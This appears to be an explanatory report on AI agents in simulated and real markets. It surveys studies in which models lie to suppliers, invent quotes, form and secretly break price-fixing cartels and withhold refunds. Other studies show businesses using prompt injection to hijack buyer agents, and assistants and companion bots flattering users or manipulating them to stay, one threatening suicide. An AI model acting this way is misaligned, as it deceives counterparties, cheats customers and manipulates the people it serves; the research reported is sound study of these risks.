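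Deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from another distributor, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, though the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double.

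In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The one-cent difference could win Sol most of its rivals' sales.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times across all runs, compared with twice for Sol and once for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 did not tell Kimi K3 about one breach for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored customers who deserved them and refunded only $8.54 across six Arena runs.

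These acts harm different people. A cartel makes customers pay more, so an agent that secretly breaks a cartel agreement cheats its rivals but usually helps customers. Opus 5's 11 breaches may have left buyers better off than keeping the agreements would have. Lying to a supplier mostly moves money from one business to another, while failing to pay a refund keeps money owed to a customer.

### Lies and mistakes in emails

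Li and colleagues studied the Arena more systematically, using 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years and 13 models. The agents had instructions to run their business profitably. The researchers found nothing about deception or collusion in the instructions they could read.

Li and colleagues classed 12.6 percent of emails as misaligned (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 16.6), meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. To classify the emails, one AI model labelled each one, a program compared its factual claims with the simulation's records, and another model read a summary of the sender's reasoning.

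Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Most concerned past payments or deliveries between agents. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank ledgers, and in 73 percent of cases the sender had read its ledger within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 131 of the emails with false claims. None confirmed an intention to deceive, but the summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning. Summaries for another 69 emails, which had looked innocent, showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something. There could therefore be far more or far fewer lies than the headline figure suggests.

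Bad conduct also seemed to spread. If an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a counterparty, the odds that its next email to that counterparty was misaligned were 65 percent higher. A 10 percent chance of misalignment, for example, would become about 15.5 percent. Li and colleagues did not test what caused this pattern. If one agent's dishonesty does provoke another's, constraints could weaken even in a market where dishonest agents never grow or win customers.

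The same emails offer some evidence against steady erosion. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 percent every 30 days over the year, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had expected. Bankruptcies among the worst offenders cannot explain all of the decline, because individual agents also became less likely to send misaligned emails. But the Arena has no new generation of agents that copy the most profitable ones, so it does not fully test the selection argument.

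### Did honesty cost profit?

Press reports often mix up balances from Andon's two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that figure comes from the single-agent test. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Futurism's average of just over $8,000 for Opus 4.6 also comes from the single-agent test.

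The difference is large because competition usually reduces profits. The 12 models that Li and colleagues could compare averaged $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena.

Opus 4.8 lost in the Arena to GPT-5.5 and to Opus 4.7, which had lied and colluded. Honesty may not be why Opus 4.8 lost, because it also made poor business decisions. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept charging more than its competitors for Coke after sales had stopped.

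Honesty could explain one of Opus 4.8's failings. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and an agent that won't invent a competing quote gives up a useful bargaining tactic. The other failings look more like incompetence. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it kept running out of memory and losing track of earlier events. It did better with less reasoning, though still worse than Opus 4.7. In a post relayed by Backlist, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs also points to Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 was weak against adversarial agents. The training that made it more honest may also have made it more trusting, but nobody has tested this.

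Other results suggest the opposite. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited Andon's results to say that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Fable 5 lied and proposed cartels but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In July, Sol broke far fewer agreements than Opus 5 and earned slightly more, but Kimi K3 broke the fewest and earned the least.

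The models differ so much in skill that these comparisons cannot isolate how much an agent loses by being honest. A better test would run one model against the same rivals with and without an instruction to be honest. The contact database in *Toolflation* comes closest to this. Its description changed while the tool and the model stayed the same, but its rivals' descriptions were changing too. This case suggests that sellers with little to offer lose a lot by being honest. A skilled vending agent can also make money through good stock and prices.

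### Simulations, prompts and small samples

Models may lie in these tests because they recognise them as games, and they might still be honest in real business. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". According to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish a test from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life.

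A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks this restraint came more from fear of bad consequences than from ethics. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. The tests could overstate or understate how often these models would cheat real customers. Less than a week before Andon published its results, Anthropic's own tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in Anthropic's other recent models, so a low rate of deception in a developer's audit does not guarantee that a model will be honest in a competitive simulation.

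Another objection is that giving an agent no goal except winning in effect permits it to cheat. *Toolflation* shows that wording can matter a great deal for some models. But real firms will also tell seller agents to sell, and many won't think to add a sentence about honesty.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including airline refunds and debt collection. To separate the effects of incentives and orders, it gave each agent no conflicting incentive, a private business goal that favoured the company, or an explicit instruction to deny what the customer was owed and give a false explanation. In one example from the benchmark, a customer is owed a refund to her card, but the agent invents a rule about opened packages to refuse it. With only the business goal, some models rarely made false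 claims, while others made them in several areas. The explicit instruction substantially increased lying in most models.

Those customer-service agents had no competitors, and Opus 4.6 also seems to have withheld refunds in a test without rivals. A conflict between the principal and the customer can therefore be enough to make an agent lie. *Toolflation* did not include a market with a single seller, so it cannot show how much of the exaggeration came from competition. Competition probably contributed to the collapse under Gemini, since the contact database's seller took its false description from more successful competitors.

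Small samples weaken some of these results much more than others. Buyers' success collapsed in all six runs with Gemini sellers, across two kinds of market and two buyer agents, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Andon's rankings rest on five or six runs each, so a single unusual year can change an average a lot. Li and colleagues had as few as 21 emails for one model and warn against reading their figures as a stable ranking.

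### How much depends on the model

Among models given the same incentive, the share of misaligned emails in the Arena ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent. Models that earned more in the single-agent test were neither more nor less honest.

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it misleads others. Petersson told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that Claude models lied to suppliers and coordinated prices at far higher rates than other frontier models. In the emails between agents, however, Anthropic's models averaged 15.2 percent, compared with 11.9 for Google's and 11.2 for OpenAI's. The emails don't include lies to suppliers, which may explain part of the difference from Petersson's account. Differences between versions from the same developer were more than four times as large as differences between developers. A firm that upgrades its seller agent to the next version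 could therefore get quite different conduct, as the changes from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5 suggest.

The harm also depends on the market. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool ended up with 90 percent of Claude Code's choices but only 8 percent of Codex's. The sellers had the same model and instructions, so the tool's share depended on which agent was buying.

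A model's honesty in one market also doesn't predict its honesty in another. Opus 5 and Sol both stayed close to the evidence when they wrote tool descriptions in *Toolflation*, but when they ran vending machines in the July Arena, Opus 5 invented quotes and Sol betrayed a cartel it had proposed.

The two settings differ in ways that might matter. A tool's seller wrote a public description and started each round with no memory, while a vending agent negotiated in private over a simulated year. The vending agent could also win a discount the same day by lying. A developer that tests a model only on product listings could miss how the model behaves when it bargains.

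## Can buyers and their agents tell good offers from bad ones?

A false listing does little harm to buyers who recognize it as false, but buyers who can't tell false listings from true ones may stop trusting honest sellers too. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this distrust can shut down most of a market even if nobody lies.

### The market for lemons

Suppose half of the second-hand phones on a marketplace are sound and worth 10 to a buyer, and the other half are faulty "lemons" worth 2. Owners know which kind they have. They want at least 8 for a sound phone and at least 1 for a lemon, so every sale would create value. A buyer who can't tell the phones apart will pay at most the average value, 6. The owners of sound phones therefore keep them, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to 2 or less. Each unsold sound phone means a lost gain of 2. Sound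 phones could still sell if they made up at least three quarters of the total, because the average value would then be at least 8.

A buyer agent could bring sound phones back to the market by making inspection cheaper. Hiring a human expert who charges 3 to examine a phone isn't worthwhile, because the sale of a sound phone creates only 2 in value. An agent might look up the serial number and read every review for almost nothing, and it wouldn't have to be perfectly accurate. If it classifies each phone correctly with probability a, a buyer will pay up to 10a + 2(1 − a) for a phone that passes. This reaches 8, the least that sellers of sound phones will accept, when a is 0.75. At 70 percent accuracy, the buyer would pay at most 7.6, and sound phones would stay off the market.

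Comparing offers is a weaker remedy. An agent can easily read a thousand listings, but it learns nothing about quality if the owners of lemons write the same descriptions as everyone else. Sorting by price doesn't help either, because a lemon's owner can always charge less. Buyers in Tang and colleagues' tool market lost out in this way when Gemini sellers copied each other's claims. An agent needs evidence that a seller can't easily fake, such as an independent test result or a record of past sales.

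### When sellers are honest

An agent may choose badly even when sellers are honest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want empanadas and free parking. Her agent searches a directory, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one.

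A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every one of her requirements. An order that does is worth twice the average price of its items, so if those items usually cost $10, a customer who pays $10 gains $10. If she required parking and the restaurant has none, she loses the $10.

When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total customer welfare. In the more realistic version, agents wrote their own queries and got results in pages of ten, matched only on menu items. The commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking amenities, but no better than choosing at random among restaurants that met all the requirements.

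When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. These results don't support the hope that buyer agents will compare every offer because searching takes them so little effort.

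One reason may be that agents rarely waited for a second offer. The first proposal won between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responders, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold (60 percent for the first proposal and 13.3 percent for the third). A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the others are no better. The larger danger is to competition. If an agent accepts the first proposal that leaves its customer any gain, the fastest restaurant can charge $19 for a meal the customer values at $20, and a slower rival gains nothing by charging $9. The simulated businesses did not adapt to the agents' habits, so the experiment does not show whether prices would rise this far.

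Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards or customer numbers, warning of food poisoning at competitors, or using prompt injection, which hides instructions to the reading agent inside a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but a strong injection claiming that rival restaurants were under investigation worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business that used prompt injection. Fake credentials and fake popularity also misled the two small models.

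Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models, which may well do better. But researchers still take order effects seriously. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of hotel-booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model has shown that it isn't simply following the order of the options.

### One deceiver with many names

Reviews should help buyers avoid lemons, provided a seller with a bad record cannot start again under a new name. *Agent Bazaar*, by Karten and colleagues, simulates a used-car market where a dishonest seller can do this. Twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers for 50 rounds. One deceiver controls three, six or nine of the seller identities, writes in a different style for each and always passes off poor cars as better ones. Buyers see up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, which is the share of its last ten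 reviews that were positive. Each new identity starts with a reputation of 0.8, and the deceiver replaces any identity whose reputation falls below 0.3.

A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. Someone who pays $45,000 for a mint car gains $5,000, while someone who pays the same for a poor car loses $40,000, as much as eight buyers of mint cars gain. At these prices, buyers lose money on average if more than one car in nine is a poor one sold as mint.

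The deceiver's share of sellers' revenue was much smaller than its share of the identities. With three of the twelve identities, it took less than 5 percent of revenue, and with nine it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model did the buying. Gemini 3 Flash buyers were harder to fool than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 buyers. But trade shrank as the number of false identities grew, from about ten bids a round with three to six with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers passing on suspicious listings, which is an example of the lemons problem. Part of the decline could simply be due to having fewer honest sellers, since only three remain when nine identities are false.

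Buyers made poor use of the reviews. Honest sellers had almost perfect reputations, while the deceiver's identities averaged 0.4 to 0.5. A rule against buying from sellers rated below 0.7 would have screened out many of the frauds, but not a new identity that hadn't cheated anyone yet.

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a sceptical prompt. It listed normal prices for each grade of car, warned that some sellers lie, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. When the deceiver used six false identities and the buyers ran on Gemini, the prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 percent without reducing trade much. Buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even, which is about as well as they would have done by not buying. The price list helps only when a seller asks too much for the grade they claim. Buyers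 can use it to catch a seller who asks $45,000 for a car described as fair, but not one who describes a wreck as mint and asks the same price.

Reinforcement learning on the same market produced a more careful buyer. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B detected 88 percent of fraudulent listings before training and 92 percent afterwards, and it bought 11 percent of them. The detection rate varied between 87 and 95 percent during training, so the four-point gain means little by itself, but the number of false identities also rose from three to about seven in that time. The trained buyer was also wary of honest sellers, accepting only 17 to 33 percent of their offers. It was the only trained buyer, alongside eleven untrained ones, so the experiment doesn't show how honest sellers would fare if every buyer were this cautious. The main market results come from only three runs per setting.

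### What moves a shopping agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents a mock shop page with eight products, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows and asked them to buy one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The first row is calculated from the published estimates, without accounting for the product that this one displaces.

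| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Allouah and colleagues express these effects as equivalent price changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4, while multiplying its price by k multiplies those odds by k^−1.62. The two effects cancel when k is about 2.1, so a seller whose product moves into the top row can roughly double its price without losing sales. The equivalent price increase is similar for GPT-4.1, but only 17 percent for Gemini. Within a row, the three models favoured different columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference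 from the bottom row to the top. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of data made much difference.

The agents were sensible in other ways, preferring cheap, well-reviewed products and giving less weight to advertising. A label saying that only a few items were left, a familiar way to hurry human shoppers, had no clear effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. But the agents also made simple mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent.

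The researchers also had a seller agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer agent, without inventing features. This raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points. Because the products had not changed, the gain was business stealing unless the new text revealed something useful.

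Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, who also favour the top of a page, so their results don't show that agents shop worse than people. But a bias shared by every copy of a model does not cancel out across buyers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also measures each marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, and finds that shopping agents respond to only some cues, in a pattern that only partly resembles human behaviour. It too reports a strong bias towards whatever is listed first.

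A platform could sell that first place. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform that learns how to rank products and six sellers that learn how much to pay for prominence and how persuasively to describe their products. When only the platform learned, buyers' surplus fell by 27 percent. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 10 percent, because the better sellers earned more per sale and so could spend more on persuasion. When both learned, it fell by 37 percent, because the platform started to rank by payment, which let sellers of weak products buy the positions where persuasion works best. When the ranking rule was fixed, persuasion hurt buyers if the platform ranked purely by payment, but not if payment had two thirds of the weight or less. Affonso tested nothing in between.

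The shopper in this simulation is a formula rather than a live model, and the formula makes position count for eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. That looks too high, because Allouah and colleagues estimate that an extra quarter of a star is enough to offset the advantage of the top row for all three models. The ratings of rival products often differ by less than that, but the 37 percent is still probably an overestimate for agents like these.

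### Stronger and weaker agents

A buyer can also lose because the other side has a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in the office chat system. Claude first interviewed each person about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Employees carried out the deals from only one version of the market, bringing in the goods and swapping them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

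Anthropic ran three other versions at the same time for research, making four in total. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

People represented by Haiku got worse deals than people represented by Opus. Opus users completed about two more deals each. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Agents chose their own deals, so some of the price gap could come from Opus finding more eager partners rather than bargaining better. Instructions to haggle aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales, so a user could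 not easily make up for a weak model with a better prompt.

The price gap only moves money between colleagues. The extra deals might have been a gain for everyone, but Opus users may have taken deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The four versions produced 782 deals in total, and the three that didn't count averaged 199 each, so there is no sign that the mixed markets traded less overall.

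Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced middle, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With only 28 people, though, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, so many of them may have sensed a difference. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and none of the Haiku deals led to a real exchange.

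If people often fail to notice bad deals, the risk of losing customers will put little pressure on buyer agents to find good ones. Trust in an agent could make this worse. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that look good can discourage people from exploring other options themselves, where they might have found a better deal.

A buyer agent may then be a lemon itself. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to the choice between AI systems and explains why publishing test scores may not be enough. Some poor systems are accurate on standard tests but fail on unfamiliar cases. Their makers willingly publish the accuracy scores, and users can't identify these systems unless makers also disclose how well they generalise. A Haiku user could not have predicted from a high score on a shopping benchmark what the agent would accept for the bicycle.

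## What competition for users has done to deployed AI assistants

Users who can't judge an assistant's advice still know whether they liked it. Developers can measure this by how many answers users approve of, how much time they spend with the assistant and how often they return. These measurements push assistants towards accuracy if people like accurate answers best, but towards flattery if people prefer to hear that they are right.

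A developer with no rivals would also want people to use its product more, so competition may not be the reason an assistant flatters users or tries to keep them from leaving. Most of the evidence shows only which behaviors users reward. To show that competition causes these behaviors, researchers would have to compare similar assistants under weaker and stronger competition, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

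### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

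OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

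As a simplified example, suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the main signal and loses by 0.2 on each of three new signals. If OpenAI adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still wins by 0.175 (0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.2). If it adds all three, the main signal keeps only a quarter of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.075. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem.

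The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

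OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt in response to the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to block releases over problems with behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some releases. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

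Neither post attributes the result to competition. As in El and Zou's experiment, training on an audience's approval is enough to explain it. Pressure from rivals may have made OpenAI more willing to overrule its testers, but its account contains no evidence of this. The withdrawal shows that a developer can go against a popularity measure, although OpenAI may have feared that users would eventually tire of the flattery.

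### Flattery that users prefer

OpenAI's mistake was extreme, but milder flattery was common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o and some of Meta's Llama-3 models, so newer models may behave differently. The prompts were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

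The study's main finding is that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The 49 appears to be in percentage points, because it is the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, which would put the models at about 87 percent. On the Reddit posts, the models took the user's side 51 percent of the time, although the forum's members had ruled against all of these users. That comparison makes people look stricter than they are, since individual readers often disagree with the forum's verdict, but Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold with other human baselines.

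They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where most people would think they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One of these experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical assistant. The table shows the differences in average ratings between participants who got the flattering version and those who got the critical one.

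| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +15% | +9% |

The effects on judgment were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles real use. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of participants who got the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got the flattering one. The experiments had no neutral assistant, so criticism may have caused some of this gap by making people more willing to apologise. The figures also don't measure the harm of flattery relative to getting no advice.

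The higher quality ratings matter most for competition. The argument that repeat business keeps sellers honest assumes that customers leave when a seller serves them badly. Here, flattery made participants trust the assistant more and raised their stated likelihood of returning by about 13 percent. They seem not to have recognised the flattery, since Fortune (2026) reports that they rated flattering and critical answers about equally objective. Some of the harm falls on a third party, the friend or partner who doesn't get an apology.

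Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to stop assistants from flattering users. Their results only partly support this, because each participant used one assistant rather than choosing between two. Participants also stated their plans to return after only one conversation, and those plans may fade if the advice turns out badly. A monopolist that wanted people to use its assistant more would have the same reason to flatter them. Competition strengthens that reason if users move to whichever assistant agrees with them most, as readers move to a baiting publisher, but it could help if some users look for an assistant that argues back.

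Asking a second assistant may not help much either. Rival assistants can correct each other when their biases differ, but models from all seven developers leaned towards agreeing with the user. Some were open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each conversation. Common training methods, such as rewarding answers that human raters like, explain their flattery more easily than competition for subscribers does.

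### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, and they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether six of these apps manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

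Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving, in 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. The average for these five is 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. Flourish focuses on wellness, sold no premium extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit.

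The comparison suggests that an app's purpose and source of revenue matter, but Flourish is the only exception, so it is unclear which of its features made the difference. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. All six apps had rivals, so competition evidently did not force every developer to behave the same way.

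De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 adults sent it a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
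|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that she is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says that it needs her | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer. The hint worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. This nearly 16-fold rise is somewhat more than the 14-fold rise De Freitas and colleagues report, but it started from almost nothing, and the extra time was under a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and others wrote back out of anger, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Three quarters of the people who kept talking repeated that they wanted to leave. A developer that measured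 only time or messages would count all of this as success.

As the final column shows, users say they would abandon an app that clings to them or threatens them, so a developer that wants to keep subscribers has a reason to remove such replies. But the hint, which held people longest, did not make them any more likely to say they would quit, so competition could replace crude manipulation with a subtler kind.

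In 2025, competition had not yet eliminated even the tactics that backfire, since around half of the manipulative replies in the apps used a tactic that made people more likely to want to quit. Developers may not have known this, or may not have intended the replies, since a language model playing a possessive lover could have learned those lines from fiction. The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, so we cannot tell from it what anyone designed them to do.

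Newer studies suggest the problem has continued. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps, of which only Replika was in the earlier audit. All five used substantial dark patterns, meaning designs that serve the company against the user's interests, to increase spending and engagement. The researchers counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever the user closes one. Linky includes slot-machine games.

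Rauh and colleagues also cite a rise in the number of active companion apps, from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. Popular apps still use manipulative designs, even though so many alternatives should have made it easy for users to leave. This is evidence against the hope that more choice will soon remove such designs. It doesn't show that new entrants made apps more manipulative, because nobody measured the same apps in 2022 with the same method.

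Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed them into staying, claimed to need their care and pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. These accounts show how far such behaviour can go but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their AI relationships online.

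General-purpose assistants can keep people talking in similar ways. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat histories of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These messages may not have caused people to keep talking, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be the ones who steer it towards romance. But a developer that trained a model to prolong conversations could reinforce such messages without knowing whether they had that effect.

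*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that users who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them. It also cites DarkBench, a benchmark that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 language models. Users can hardly avoid these patterns by switching assistants if most of the alternatives have them too.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

Until 2026, ChatGPT carried no advertisements and earned money from subscriptions and business customers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States early that year and had extended them to 89 countries by 21 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns. The advertisements appear only on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. In September, OpenAI also began testing business-sponsored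 agents with a few American advertisers.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the company's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in under 200 days. The company has more than a billion weekly users, so this is less than $1 per user per year. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* puts the company's advertising revenue target at $2.5 billion. OpenAI defends advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT available to people who don't subscribe.

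OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, one system writes the answer while another, with its own models and code, uses the conversation to find relevant ads. Suitable ads enter an auction, and the winner can appear below the answer, labeled as sponsored. The choice of ad does not affect the answer, and if the ad system is slow, the answer appears without an ad. Search Engine Journal cautions that this is OpenAI's own description and that no independent evidence confirms it.

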